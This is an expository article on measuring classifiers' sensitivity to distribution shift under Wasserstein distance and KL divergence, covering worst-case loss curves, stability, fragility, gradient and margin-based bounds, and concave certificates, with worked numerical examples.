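# Sensitivity of classifiers to distribution shift, measured by Wasserstein distance and KL divergence

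## How a change in data and a change in loss are put into one ratio

A classifier assigns each input, such as an email, one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". Its builders fit it to one set of labelled examples and count its mistakes on a second set from the same source, but the data it is then used on may differ from both. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift. Classifiers usually make more mistakes after a shift, and a classifier's sensitivity to distribution shift is the increase in its mistakes divided by the size of the shift.

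Models that score similarly on data from the original source can differ greatly in this quantity. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, trained two standard models, as an analyst in 2015 might have, to predict whether a person uses healthcare services. The two were almost equally accurate on fresh data from 2015 but differed sharply in accuracy on data from the following years.

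Measuring sensitivity requires a loss function and a measure of how much two distributions differ. Researchers combine the two in several ways, each suited to a different question.

### Loss, expected loss and kinds of shift

A loss function attaches a penalty to each prediction. The simplest is 0-1 loss, which is one for a wrong prediction and zero for a right one. Cross-entropy loss, which suits classifiers that output probabilities, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A classifier that gave the true label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Unlike cross-entropy loss, 0-1 loss does not depend on the classifier's confidence. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that are both right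 on three examples out of four. One gives its wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.8. Their 0-1 losses are identical, although the second is more confident in its mistake.

The reference distribution, P, is the distribution of inputs and labels used to train or test the classifier. The shifted distribution, Q, is the different distribution it is applied to. Expected loss, written E_P[loss] or E_Q[loss], is the loss averaged over P or Q. With 0-1 loss, it is the error rate.

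A spam filter may encounter several kinds of difference between P and Q. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes. For example, people start writing from their phones and messages get shorter, but any given message is as likely to be spam as before. Under label shift, the mix of labels changes, as when spam goes from a fifth of the mail to half of it but the spam itself looks the same. Under conditional shift, the label for a given input changes, as when a newsletter that readers used to welcome now counts as junk. Real shifts often combine these types.

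### Two yardsticks for the size of a shift

Picture each distribution as a heap of earth. The Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of reshaping one heap into the other. In symbols, for order p,

W_p(P, Q) = ( min over π of E_π[ c(z, z′)^p ] )^(1/p)

Here z and z′ are data points, each an input with its label, and π is a transport plan, which specifies how much mass moves from each point of P to each point of Q. The ground cost c is the penalty for moving one data point to another. For numerical inputs, c is usually the ordinary distance between them.

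KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) ignores how far apart points lie and compares only their probabilities. It is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of how much likelier Q makes a data point than P does:

KL(Q||P) = sum over z of Q(z) · ln( Q(z) / P(z) )

For continuous data an integral over densities replaces the sum. If Q contains points that P rules out, the divergence is infinite.

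Suppose the inputs take only the values 0 and 1. P gives each value probability 0.5, and Q gives 0.2 to the value 0 and 0.8 to the value 1. The optimal transport plan moves 0.3 of the probability mass from 0 to 1, a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance of order 1 is 0.3, and that of order 2 is the square root of 0.3, or about 0.55. The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) is 0.8 · ln(1.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.4) = 0.193. Swapping P and Q gives 0.223, so the order of the arguments matters.

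If the second value is 10 instead of 1, the Wasserstein distance rises tenfold to 3, while the KL divergence stays at 0.193. If instead the probabilities stay at one half each and both values increase by 0.01, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, but the KL divergence is infinite because Q puts all its mass on values that P never produces. So KL divergence suits changes in how often familiar cases occur, and Wasserstein distance can also handle cases that are themselves slightly different. But Wasserstein distance depends on units. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (2021) points out that any reversible re-expression of the inputs leaves KL divergence unchanged, whereas taking logarithms of a variable, a routine step in empirical work, can change the Wasserstein distance and any robustness score based on it.

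The ground cost must also cover changes of label. A common convention makes the cost of changing a label infinite, so that mass can move between inputs but not between classes. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) adopts this convention on the assumption that the recorded labels are fully reliable. It also uses the squared distance between inputs, so its figures may not be directly comparable with those from papers that use the plain distance, since a move of 0.2 has a ground cost of 0.2 under the plain distance and 0.04 under the squared one.

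### The worst-case loss curve

Neither yardstick depends on the classifier. The link comes from asking how much harm a shift of a given size could do. Write D(Q, P) for whichever distance is in use. The worst-case loss curve is

C(d) = max { E_Q[loss] − E_P[loss] : D(Q, P) ≤ d }

The curve gives, for each shift size d, the largest rise in expected loss that any shift of size at most d can cause. It starts at zero and can't fall, since a larger d only adds shifts to choose from. For KL divergence and order-1 Wasserstein distance it is also concave, meaning that each further unit of shift adds at most as much loss as the one before. The curve comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research that mainly fixes d in advance and looks for the decision with the lowest worst-case loss over shifts up to that size. The sensitivity measures are derived from the curve's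 shape.

Local sensitivity is the steepness of the curve at its start, the limit of C(d)/d as d shrinks to zero. Stability is the curve read backwards: fix an unacceptable level of loss y, and stability is the smallest d at which E_P[loss] + C(d) reaches y. Fragility needs a target τ, a level of expected loss that the user is content with. It is the smallest number k for which

E_Q[loss] ≤ τ + k · D(Q, P) for every Q

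On a graph of worst-case loss against shift size, fragility is the slope of the shallowest straight line that starts at height τ and never dips below the curve. No Q at distance d has a loss above the curve's height there, E_P[loss] + C(d), so such a line satisfies the inequality for every Q. Fragility is therefore the largest value of (E_P[loss] + C(d) − τ)/d over all d above zero, or zero if that value is negative.

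Two invented classifiers illustrate the readings. Classifier A has an error rate of 10%. Its worst-case error rises in straight segments to 20% at d = 0.2, 30% at d = 0.6 and 35% at d = 1, and stays there. Classifier B has an error rate of 13%, and its worst-case error rises in one straight line to 33% at d = 1 and stays there.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error with no shift | 10% | 13% |
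| Local sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Stability, if 14% is unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Stability, if 25% is unacceptable | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fragility, with a target of 12% | 0.4 | infinite |
| Fragility, with a target of 16% | 0.23 | 0.17 |

B's lower local sensitivity does not by itself make it the safer choice. A is safer if error must stay below 14%, because B starts so close to that level that it takes a smaller shift to push B over than A. B is safer if the limit is 25%. At a target of 12%, B's fragility is infinite because it misses the target even without a shift. Results that report both stability and fragility are easy to misread because higher stability is better but higher fragility is worse.

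When the target equals the current loss and the curve is concave, fragility equals local sensitivity (0.5 for A), because the fragility line starts where the curve starts. As the target rises, the line touches the curve further out. For A, it touches at d = 0.2 with a target of 12% and at d = 0.6 with a target of 16%. The target therefore determines whether fragility reflects small shifts or large ones. Two people who choose different targets can correctly report different fragilities for the same classifier under the same distance measure.

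### Who proposed them, and for which question

*Worst-case sensitivity* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2020) defined local sensitivity in general form; earlier work had covered only KL divergence. The definition was a response to a problem that the same researchers described more bluntly in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025): their field optimises robustness without measuring it, so nobody can say which of two decisions is more robust. The definition also covers curves that have no finite slope at zero, by dividing the rise in loss by a suitable function of d instead of d itself. In their main example, as with A and B, one decision has the lower loss on the reference data, but its loss rises faster as the data move away from it.

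Namkoong and colleagues defined stability for classifiers and decision systems using KL divergence. A similar measure appeared earlier in statistics. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes how Gupta and Rothenhäusler asked how small a shift would bring an estimated parameter to zero, where its sign is about to flip, and reported e raised to minus the KL divergence of that shift. The result lies between zero and one, and a value near one means that a tiny shift is enough to undo the finding. Blanchet and colleagues then extended stability to cover shifts that move data points as well as those that reweight them. Their measure puts one penalty on moving and another on reweighting. An infinite penalty on moving gives the KL version, and an infinite penalty on reweighting allows only moved points. When both penalties are finite, the result depends on their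 relative size, which the user has to choose.

Long, Sim and Zhou (2021) introduced fragility in *Robust Satisficing*. "Satisficing" means aiming for good enough instead of the best, which Herbert Simon observed people tend to do when facing complex, risky decisions. Distributionally robust optimisation fixes a shift size and minimises the worst-case loss within it. Robust satisficing instead fixes a target loss and, among the decisions that meet it on the reference data, picks the one with the lowest fragility. It considers shifts of any size and lets the loss exceed the target, as long as the excess stays in proportion to how far the data have moved.

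The target has to be at least the lowest loss achievable on the reference data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) follows Long and colleagues in setting it a chosen percentage above that minimum. Suppose A's 10% is the minimum. A tolerance of 20% gives a target of 12%, which only A meets. A tolerance of 60% gives a target of 16%, which B also meets, and B is then chosen because it is less fragile. Robust satisficing thus accepts some loss of performance on familiar data in exchange for loss that rises more slowly as the data shift.

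Others have since applied the idea to classifiers. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, use it to weight the votes of several trained models when label shift is the concern. Cui and colleagues replace the loss with a ranking error, a classifier's score for a negative example minus its score for a positive one, and likewise divide its excess over a target by the size of the shift.

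The choice between these measures depends on whether the engineer knows the tolerable loss, which calls for stability, or the plausible shift, which calls for the curve. For example, if a sensor's maker guarantees that its readings drift by no more than 0.2 units, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.2, and the engineer reads the curve at 0.2. If a spam filter was trained on mail that was one-fifth spam and may face mail that is half spam, the KL divergence for that change in the label mix is 0.223.

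Such cases are probably the exception. Namkoong and colleagues argue that people can usually state a tolerable error rate or financial loss from experience, whereas hardly anyone can judge what number of KL units is plausible. Long and colleagues make the same complaint about Wasserstein distance. Statistical bounds can be used to calculate how large d must be to cover the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence, but Long and colleagues note that the bounds are loose and that users tune d by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out data. Gotoh and colleagues doubt that a 95% level has anything to do with good performance.

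The argument is sound but limited. Stability takes a loss and returns a distance, and someone still has to decide whether a stability of 0.4 is large. That decision isn't needed to rank two classifiers on the same data, because the one with the larger stability ranks higher whatever the units mean, but it is needed to judge whether a single classifier is fit to use.

Some evidence also favors setting a target rather than a shift size in training. Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim (2022) report in *Robust Conic Satisficing* that robust satisficing generally beat the fixed-size approach on well-known data sets when cross-validation set the target for one and the shift size for the other. Sim helped invent the method, so this result calls for some caution. Cui and colleagues cite a proof that the two approaches are equivalent under certain conditions. If so, the gain under those conditions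 comes from a target being easier to set well. Similarly, Li and colleagues found in their own experiments that robust satisficing was less sensitive to tuning.

### The observed ratio, and a worked example

Curves, thresholds and targets all concern shifts that might happen. Often an analyst has two data sets, last year's and this year's, and a classifier that did worse on the second. The observed ratio is the change in loss between the two data sets divided by the measured distance between them, so computing it doesn't require maximising to find a worst case. Applied work often measures both the change in performance and the distance without dividing one by the other. For instance, *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024) compares the drop in a classifier's performance with the Wasserstein distance, the KL divergence and other dissimilarities between the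 training images and new ones.

A simple example that can be computed exactly shows how the ratio works. Two classes, "plus" and "minus", are equally common. Inputs in the plus class follow N(+1, 1), the normal distribution with mean +1 and variance 1, and inputs in the minus class follow N(−1, 1). The classifier predicts "plus" for positive inputs and "minus" for negative ones, so its decision boundary is at zero. It misclassifies a plus example when the input falls more than one standard deviation below the class mean, which happens 15.87% of the time. By symmetry, its error rate on the minus class is the same.

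Moving both classes 0.2 towards the boundary, so that the means are +0.8 and −0.8, raises the error to 21.19%, an increase of 5.32 percentage points.

For the Wasserstein distance of this shift, changing a label counts as an infinite distance, so each class has to move to its new position separately. Moving every point by 0.2 achieves this, and no transport plan has a smaller average distance, because the mean of each class has to move by 0.2. Since every point moves equally far, the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 for every order p. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared difference between their means divided by twice the variance, which gives 0.04/2 = 0.02 for each class and 0.02 overall.

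The rise in loss of 0.0532 comes to 0.266 per unit of Wasserstein distance and 2.66 per unit of KL divergence. These ratios have different units, so they don't show that the classifier is ten times as sensitive by one measure as by the other. The Wasserstein ratio also depends on the units of the inputs. If every input is multiplied by ten, as when centimetres are converted to millimetres, the classifier makes the same mistakes, but the Wasserstein ratio drops from 0.266 to 0.0266 while the KL ratio stays the same.

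The ratio also depends on whether the analyst has labels. Without them, the optimal transport plan may match inputs from different classes. The Wasserstein distance between the inputs before and after the shift is then 0.126 instead of 0.2, and the same rise in error gives a ratio of 0.42.

This shift changes both the distribution of inputs and the probability of each label given the input, while the labels stay split half and half. The move puts more inputs near zero and lowers the probability that an input of exactly 1 is a plus from 0.88 to 0.83.

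In this example, the error rises because the problem gets harder. Answering by sign is the optimal rule for these two classes both before and after the move, but the lowest achievable error rises from 15.87% to 21.19%. The ratio would also be 0.266 if the lowest achievable error had stayed at 15.87% and the classifier's rule were no longer optimal. Judging whether a classifier is brittle therefore also requires knowing how well one trained on the new data would do.

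### Direction

If both classes instead move 0.2 the other way, to +1.2 and −1.2, the Wasserstein distance is again 0.2 and the KL divergence again 0.02, but the error falls to 11.51%. The observed ratios are −0.218 and −2.18. A miscalibrated sensor might instead shift both classes 0.2 to the right, to +1.2 and −0.8. The plus class then becomes easier to classify and the minus class harder, so the effects nearly cancel. The error is 16.35%, and the ratio is only 0.024 per unit of Wasserstein distance.

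All three shifts have the same size under both measures, but the ratio ranges from −0.218 to 0.266. A single observed ratio therefore describes a classifier under one particular shift and does not bound the ratio for another shift of the same size, which is why the worst case is used. The worst-case ratio is higher than 0.266, because a shift of the same size concentrated on inputs near the decision boundary increases the loss more.

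### Why dividing by KL divergence misbehaves for small shifts

The last trouble is with the arithmetic of the ratio. Repeat the move towards the boundary in different sizes:

| Move of each class | Rise in error (percentage points) | Rise per unit of Wasserstein distance | Rise per unit of KL | Rise per unit of √KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.56 | 0.289 | 1.44 | 0.409 |
| 0.2 | 5.32 | 0.266 | 2.66 | 0.376 |
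| 0.1 | 2.54 | 0.254 | 5.08 | 0.359 |
| 0.01 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 48.6 | 0.344 |

For a small shift m, the error rises by about 0.242m, the Wasserstein distance is m, and the KL divergence is m²/2. As m shrinks, the rise in error per unit of Wasserstein distance approaches 0.242, the height of the normal density one standard deviation from its mean. The rise per unit of KL divergence is about 0.484/m, so it roughly doubles each time m halves and grows without bound.

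The classifier is the same in every row, but the ratio is 5.08 for a shift of 0.1 and 1.44 for a shift of 0.4. Two analysts who each saw only one of these shifts might well conclude that they had different classifiers.

The cause lies in KL divergence and would be there for nearly any classifier. The divergence is zero when Q equals P, positive everywhere else, and smooth, so for small changes in the probabilities it grows with the square of the change. Expected loss changes in direct proportion to the probabilities, so the curve of worst-case loss under KL divergence leaves zero vertically, like the graph of a square root. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) showed that for small shifts the largest possible rise in an expected loss grows with the square root of the KL limit, and called that root the "correct scaling" for the effect of a wrong model. Gotoh and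 colleagues generalised the rule by showing that if changing the probabilities by a small amount m produces a distance d of order m^k, the worst-case rise grows like d^(1/k). For KL divergence, k is 2.

Under KL divergence, the change in loss is divided by the square root of the divergence, so local sensitivity is the limit of C(d)/√d as d goes to 0, which is finite. In the last column of the table, this ratio settles at 0.342 and changes by less than a fifth over a fortyfold range of moves. In this example, the two classes keep their shape and shift as a whole, so √KL equals the move divided by √2, and the column is the Wasserstein column multiplied by 1.41.

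Fragility divides by the plain KL divergence and avoids the problem in another way. Its line starts at the target loss, above the curve's starting point, so the curve's vertical start does no harm as long as the target is above the current loss. The problem returns when the gap between them closes. For label shift, Cetinkaya and colleagues prove that fragility under KL divergence is approximately half the variance of the loss across classes, divided by this gap. Halving a small gap therefore about doubles the fragility, so a fragility figure under KL divergence means little without its target.

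## Theory: sensitivity when shift is measured by Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance measures how far data points move, so a classifier's sensitivity under it depends on how steeply the loss rises as an input moves. Most of the theory is about whether the relevant steepness is the worst anywhere in the input space or the typical steepness where the data lie. In this section, the ground cost is the plain distance between inputs, and changing a label has infinite cost, so labels stay fixed.

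### The Lipschitz bound

The Lipschitz constant of a loss, L, is its steepest slope: the smallest number for which loss(z′) − loss(z) ≤ L · c(z, z′) for every pair of data points z and z′. For any shifted distribution Q,

E_Q[loss] − E_P[loss] ≤ L · W_1(P, Q)

This follows from the transport plan that moves P to Q with the smallest average distance, W_1(P, Q). The plan's starting points are distributed as P and its endpoints as Q, so the rise in expected loss is the average change in loss over the moves, weighted by mass. Each move raises the loss by at most L times its length, so the expected loss rises by at most L · W_1(P, Q).

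The worst-case loss curve therefore never rises above the line L · d. The order-1 distance is never larger than a higher-order distance, so the same bound holds for every order p. Local sensitivity is at most L, and so is fragility for any target at or above the current loss. Stability is at least the gap between the unacceptable loss and the current loss, divided by L.

The bound can be well above the actual increase in loss, as the two-class example from the previous section shows. Suppose the classifier also outputs probabilities, and gives "plus" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) at input x, which is the true probability for those two classes. Its cross-entropy loss on a plus example is ln(1 + e^(−2x)). The absolute slope of this loss is twice the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. It is 0.24 at the centre of the plus class, x = 1, and approaches 2, the Lipschitz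 constant, far on the wrong side of the boundary. So a shift of size 0.2 can raise the average cross-entropy loss by at most 0.4. Moving both classes 0.2 towards the boundary raises it by only 0.099.

### The dual form

Whether some other shift of size 0.2 does reach 0.4 is a question about a maximum over all distributions Q, which looks hopeless to search. Duality turns it into a search over a single number, λ:

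max of E_Q[loss] over all Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ d
= min over λ ≥ 0 of { λ · d^p + E_P[ max over z′ of ( loss(z′) − λ · c(z, z′)^p ) ] }

λ acts as a penalty on moving data points. Each point z moves to the location where the loss minus the penalty is highest, and it stays where it is if no move raises the loss by more than the penalty.

One half of the equation has a short proof. For any Q within distance d, the average of c^p over the optimal transport plan is at most d^p, so subtracting λ times that average from the expected loss and adding λ · d^p can't lower the total. Replacing each point's destination in the plan with the one that maximises loss minus λ · c^p can't lower the total either. The expression in curly brackets is therefore an upper bound on the expected loss for every λ ≥ 0, and so is its lowest value over λ. Blanchet and Murthy proved the other half, that some Q within distance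 d reaches this lowest value or comes arbitrarily close to it. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) summarises their theorem, which holds for every finite order under fairly general assumptions on the loss and the ground cost.

In the example, with order 1, no point moves if the penalty per unit distance is above 2, because no slope exceeds 2. If the penalty is below 2, moving any point further into the wrong side increases its net gain without limit, so the expression is infinite. The best penalty is therefore 2. The worst-case rise is 2d, which equals the Lipschitz bound for every d.

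A shift can nearly reach the limit of 0.4 by moving one example in 500 a distance of 100 to the wrong side of the decision boundary and leaving the rest alone. The average distance moved is 0.2. Each moved example now has a loss of about 198, so the average loss rises by 0.396. The order-1 Wasserstein distance allows this because it restricts only the average distance moved.

The same happens for linear classifiers in general. Such a classifier computes a score w · x + b from input features x, weights w and a constant b. The steepest slope of its cross-entropy loss is the dual norm of w, the largest rise in score that a move of length 1 can cause. With weights 3 and 4, it is 5 if length is Euclidean distance, and 7 if length is the largest change in any single feature. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*,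 give sufficient conditions for the worst-case loss to equal the average loss plus a penalty of this kind, including a weakened form of the Lipschitz property for the loss. The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) shows that in training, the allowed shift d becomes the weight on a dual-norm penalty. Robust training of a linear classifier is then a form of regularised training, which discourages large weights.

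Under the order-1 distance, the local sensitivity of a linear classifier's cross-entropy loss is the dual norm of its weights, regardless of the data. Fragility has the same value for every target at or above the current loss. This is a drawback for measuring sensitivity, because doubling all the weights and the constant term doubles both measures without changing the label the classifier gives any input. Le and colleagues show that cross-entropy and error can rank two classifiers in opposite orders.

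### The gradient formula

For orders above 1, the data matter again. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is the vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length, written |∇loss|, is the slope in that direction. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, proved that for orders p strictly between 1 and infinity

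limit of C(d)/d as d → 0 = ( E_P[ |∇loss|^q ] )^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The right-hand side is the q-norm of the gradient over the data. For order 2, q is also 2, and local sensitivity is the root mean square of the gradient's length. (Lam's formula for KL divergence depends on how the loss itself varies over the data, not on its slope.)

The proof has two parts, an upper bound and a lower bound. For the upper bound, the rise in loss along each move equals the average slope along the way times the length of the move. By Hölder's inequality, the average rise is at most the q-norm of these slopes times the p-norm of the lengths. A Wasserstein distance of at most d means that the p-norm of the lengths is at most d, so C(d)/d is at most the q-norm of the slopes. As d shrinks, the moves get shorter and the slopes along them approach the slopes at the data.

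For the lower half, Bartl and colleagues construct a shift that achieves this value. They move each point in the direction of its gradient by the distance

d · ( |∇loss| / q-norm of the gradient )^(q−1)

Moving the points by these distances uses exactly the full budget and, to first order, raises the loss by d times the q-norm. In this worst small shift, every point moves in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and under order 2 a point with twice the slope moves twice as far.

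The theorem requires the loss to have a continuous gradient that grows no faster than the (p−1)th power of the input's size, so that a few points moved very far cannot dominate the average. The data must have a finite p-th moment, as every finite test set does. Cross-entropy on a linear classifier satisfies these conditions, but a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, does not, because the gradient of its loss is discontinuous at some inputs.

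In the two-class example, the gradient has an average length of 0.45 and a root mean square length of 0.67. The local sensitivity of the cross-entropy loss under the order-2 Wasserstein distance is therefore 0.67, a third of the order-1 value of 2.

Bartl and colleagues proposed the formula as a robustness measure for neural networks. It requires one gradient per data point and doesn't depend on the network's design or on the algorithm used to search for damaging inputs. Three years earlier, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt had proved a corresponding result for training in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (2017). They showed that, for a broad class of losses and small shifts, minimising the worst-case loss amounts to minimising the average loss plus a penalty on the gradient's norm.

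Bartl and colleagues show that, for small d, choosing a new classifier for each d to minimize the worst-case loss brings no first-order gain over keeping a classifier with the lowest ordinary loss. If several classifiers tie for the lowest ordinary loss, the best one to keep is the one with the smallest gradient norm. Any further first-order protection would reduce accuracy on the reference data, and when d is tiny this loss of accuracy outweighs the protection.

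### How the order changes the ranking

A q-norm with a large q gives most weight to the largest values. Since q rises as p falls, a low order p emphasises the data points with the largest gradients, and a high order weights all points more evenly. Two invented classifiers illustrate this. One has gradients of length 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0 at its three data points, and the other has gradients of length 1.0 at all three of its points.

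| Order of the distance | Local sensitivity, gradients 0.1, 0.2, 2.0 | Local sensitivity, gradients 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity (q = 1) | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 3 (q = 1.5) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 (q = 2) | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 (q = 5) | 1.61 | 1.00 |

The uneven classifier is the less sensitive of the two under Wasserstein distance of order infinity but the more sensitive under order 2. Changing only the order reverses the ranking, at an order of about 2.9.

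The worst shifts explain the reversal. Order infinity limits the longest move, so with a budget of 0.1 the worst shift moves every point 0.1, and local sensitivity is the average of the gradients. Order 2 limits the root mean square of the moves. With the same budget, the worst shift for the uneven classifier moves the point where the loss rises fastest by 0.172 and the other two by only 0.009 and 0.017.

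The choice of order is an assumption about how a shift spreads over the data. The shift from a lens that slightly blurs every photograph is like order infinity, while the shift from a few people entering their height on a form in the wrong units is closer to order 1. Le and colleagues note that order infinity, with labels fixed, is the usual setting for tests of adversarial robustness, where an attacker may change each input by up to a fixed amount. For a given d, the worst-case loss falls or stays the same as the order rises. A Wasserstein sensitivity reported without its order is incomplete, because the order can change the result of a comparison.

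### Error rates and the points nearest the boundary

Neither tool so far works for 0-1 loss, which is flat except at the decision boundary, where it jumps from zero to one. Its gradient is zero at practically every data point, so naively applying the gradient formula would give a sensitivity of zero for every classifier. The jump also makes the Lipschitz constant infinite.

The dual form still works, and it becomes simpler. Define the margin m(z) of an example as its distance from the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong for that example's label. Examples already misclassified have a margin of zero. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, use the formula

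worst-case error = min over t > 0 of { t · d + E_P[ max(0, 1 − t · m(z)) ] }

for the order-1 distance. At price t, taking an example to the boundary gains one unit of loss and costs t · m(z), so the journey pays only for examples with margins below 1/t. There is no reason to go beyond the boundary, since an error costs the same however bad it is.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that finding the worst shift for a finite test set is a fractional knapsack problem, in which capacity is limited and items can be split. A greedy algorithm solves it by moving the correctly classified example nearest the boundary, then the next nearest, and so on until the budget runs out.

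Suppose a test set has ten examples, each with probability 0.1, and the classifier misclassifies one. Of the other nine, three have margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and six have a margin of 1. If the distribution can shift by a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.05, moving the example with the smallest margin to the decision boundary uses 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of that distance, and moving the next uses 0.02. Moving the third would use 0.04, but only 0.02 remains, so half of its probability can move. The worst-case error is 10% + 10% + 10% + 5% = 35%.

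The same arithmetic also gives the largest shift for which a classifier's error stays within a chosen level. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the worst-case error is at most ρ exactly when d is no larger than ρ times the average margin of the share ρ of examples with the smallest margins. Here the smallest 35% of margins, counting the zero, average 0.143, so the worst-case error stays within 35% for d up to 0.35 × 0.143 = 0.05. An analyst can therefore calculate the stability of a classifier's error rate under order-1 distance from a sorted list of margins.

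Local sensitivity is a less reliable estimate. When the budget d is too small to move even one example completely, the worst-case error rises by d divided by the smallest nonzero margin. In the example, the slope is 1/0.1 = 10, determined by a single test point. A larger test set will usually contain a point closer to the boundary, so the estimate tends to grow with the sample size instead of converging.

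The two-class example, where the data are continuous, shows what lies at the end of that growth. The worst shift moves every correctly classified example within some distance s of the boundary onto it. By symmetry, the plus class is enough to consider. Its inputs follow N(+1, 1), so the error rises from the probability that x is below 0 to the probability that x is below s. With s = 0.2, it goes from 15.87% to 21.19%. This is the same rise as when every point moved 0.2 towards the boundary, but now only about one example in nineteen moves. The cost is

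W_1 = ∫ from 0 to 0.2 of x · φ(x − 1) dx

where φ is the standard normal density. Substituting u = x − 1 splits the integral into two known pieces:

∫ from −1 to −0.8 of (1 + u) φ(u) du = [Φ(−0.8) − Φ(−1)] + [φ(1) − φ(0.8)] = 0.0532 − 0.0477 = 0.0055

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of about 0.0055 is enough to raise the error by 0.0532, which took a distance of 0.2 with the uniform move. The rise in error per unit of distance is 0.0532/0.0055, or about 9.7, compared with 0.266 for the uniform move.

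Smaller shifts give larger ratios of added error to distance. Moving a strip of width 0.1 raises the error by 2.54 percentage points at a Wasserstein distance of 0.0013, a ratio of nearly 20. In general, if h is the density of the data at the boundary, here 0.242, a thin strip of width s contains a share h · s of the examples. Moving them gives a distance d of about h · s²/2, because they move s/2 on average. The error therefore rises by about √(2h · d), or 0.70 · √d in this example. The curve is vertical at zero, as it is under KL divergence, so its local sensitivity in the plain sense is infinite. Dividing the rise in error by √d instead, as Gotoh and colleagues' general definition allows, gives a finite sensitivity of √(2h), or 0.70, which depends only on the density of the data at the boundary.

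Higher orders penalize long moves more heavily relative to short ones, which weakens the effect. The same strip argument gives a rise proportional to d^(p/(p+1)) for order p, which is √d for order 1, d^(2/3) for order 2, and d for order infinity. The table compares the two losses from the example.

| Order | Local sensitivity of cross-entropy loss | Smallest shift that takes error to 21.19% | Rise in error per unit of that shift |
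|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.0055 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.027 | 2.0 |
| Infinity | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.27 |

Under order infinity, the uniform move of 0.2 is a worst case, because no shift of that size can bring a point to the boundary from more than 0.2 away. The observed ratio of 0.266 therefore equals the worst-case ratio under order infinity, but is far below the worst-case ratio under order 1.

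Ho-Nguyen and Wright also describe the classifier that training against this worst case would produce. On a finite training set and for small enough d, the best classifier has the largest margin among those with the fewest training errors. For larger d, the best classifier maximizes the average of the smallest margins. In their experiments with linear classifiers, standard descent methods appeared to find the best solution, even though such methods can get stuck at poor solutions on this kind of training problem.

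Margins are easy to compute for a linear classifier because the distance to the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. Le and colleagues point out that for a neural network, allocating the budget is still easy once the margins are known, but finding the exact margins can be hard. An attack algorithm that finds a misclassified input near an example gives only an upper bound on that example's margin, and so a lower bound on the worst-case error.

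### Bounding the curve for a network

The exact curve usually can't be computed for a network, so analysts bound or approximate it. For some years they have done this with Lipschitz constants and gradient norms. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) adds a third method, a concave bound.

Chu defines a data point's rate at t as the most the loss can rise when the point moves a distance of at most t. The highest rate among all data points at each t gives a single curve, and the concave certificate for order 1 is the lowest concave curve on or above it. The certificate's height at d is an upper bound on C(d). As in the proof of the Lipschitz bound, the loss at each point rises by no more than the certificate's height at the distance the point moves. Because the certificate is concave, the average of these heights is at most its height at the average distance. For other orders p, Chu applies the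 same construction to distances raised to the power p. The loss and the ground cost need not be smooth, and the Lipschitz bound is a special case.

Chu also gives a lower bound by considering shifts that move only a fraction of each data point's mass, over a distance longer than d, and choosing the most damaging distance for each point separately. The true curve lies between the two bounds. For any finite order, the bounds are either both finite for every d or both infinite for every d.

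For the ten test examples under 0-1 loss, the highest rate jumps from zero to one at 0.1, the smallest margin. The concave certificate rises linearly to one at 0.1 and stays there. With a budget of 0.05, it bounds the increase in error at 50 percentage points, while the true worst case is 25 points and the lower bound is about 12. The certificate is too high because it treats every example as being as vulnerable as the one nearest the boundary. It is exact for budgets up to 0.01, which are enough to move at most that one example across the boundary.

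| Method | What it gives | When it is loose or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz constant | An upper bound at every d and for every order | The steepest slope lies far from the data and the order is above 1; the loss levels off; the constant comes from multiplying layer by layer |
| Gradient norm at the data | An estimate that becomes exact as d shrinks to zero | d is not small; the loss curves or jumps near the data |
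| Concave certificate | An upper bound at every d, with a lower bound beside it | A few data points are far more vulnerable than the rest |

Computing the steepest slope of a whole network is hard, so analysts multiply the steepest slopes of its layers. For most networks, this overestimates the true value. If each of two layers can stretch a change by a factor of 3, the product is 9, even if no change to the input gets the full stretch from both. In a deep network, the product can be far above the actual steepest slope.

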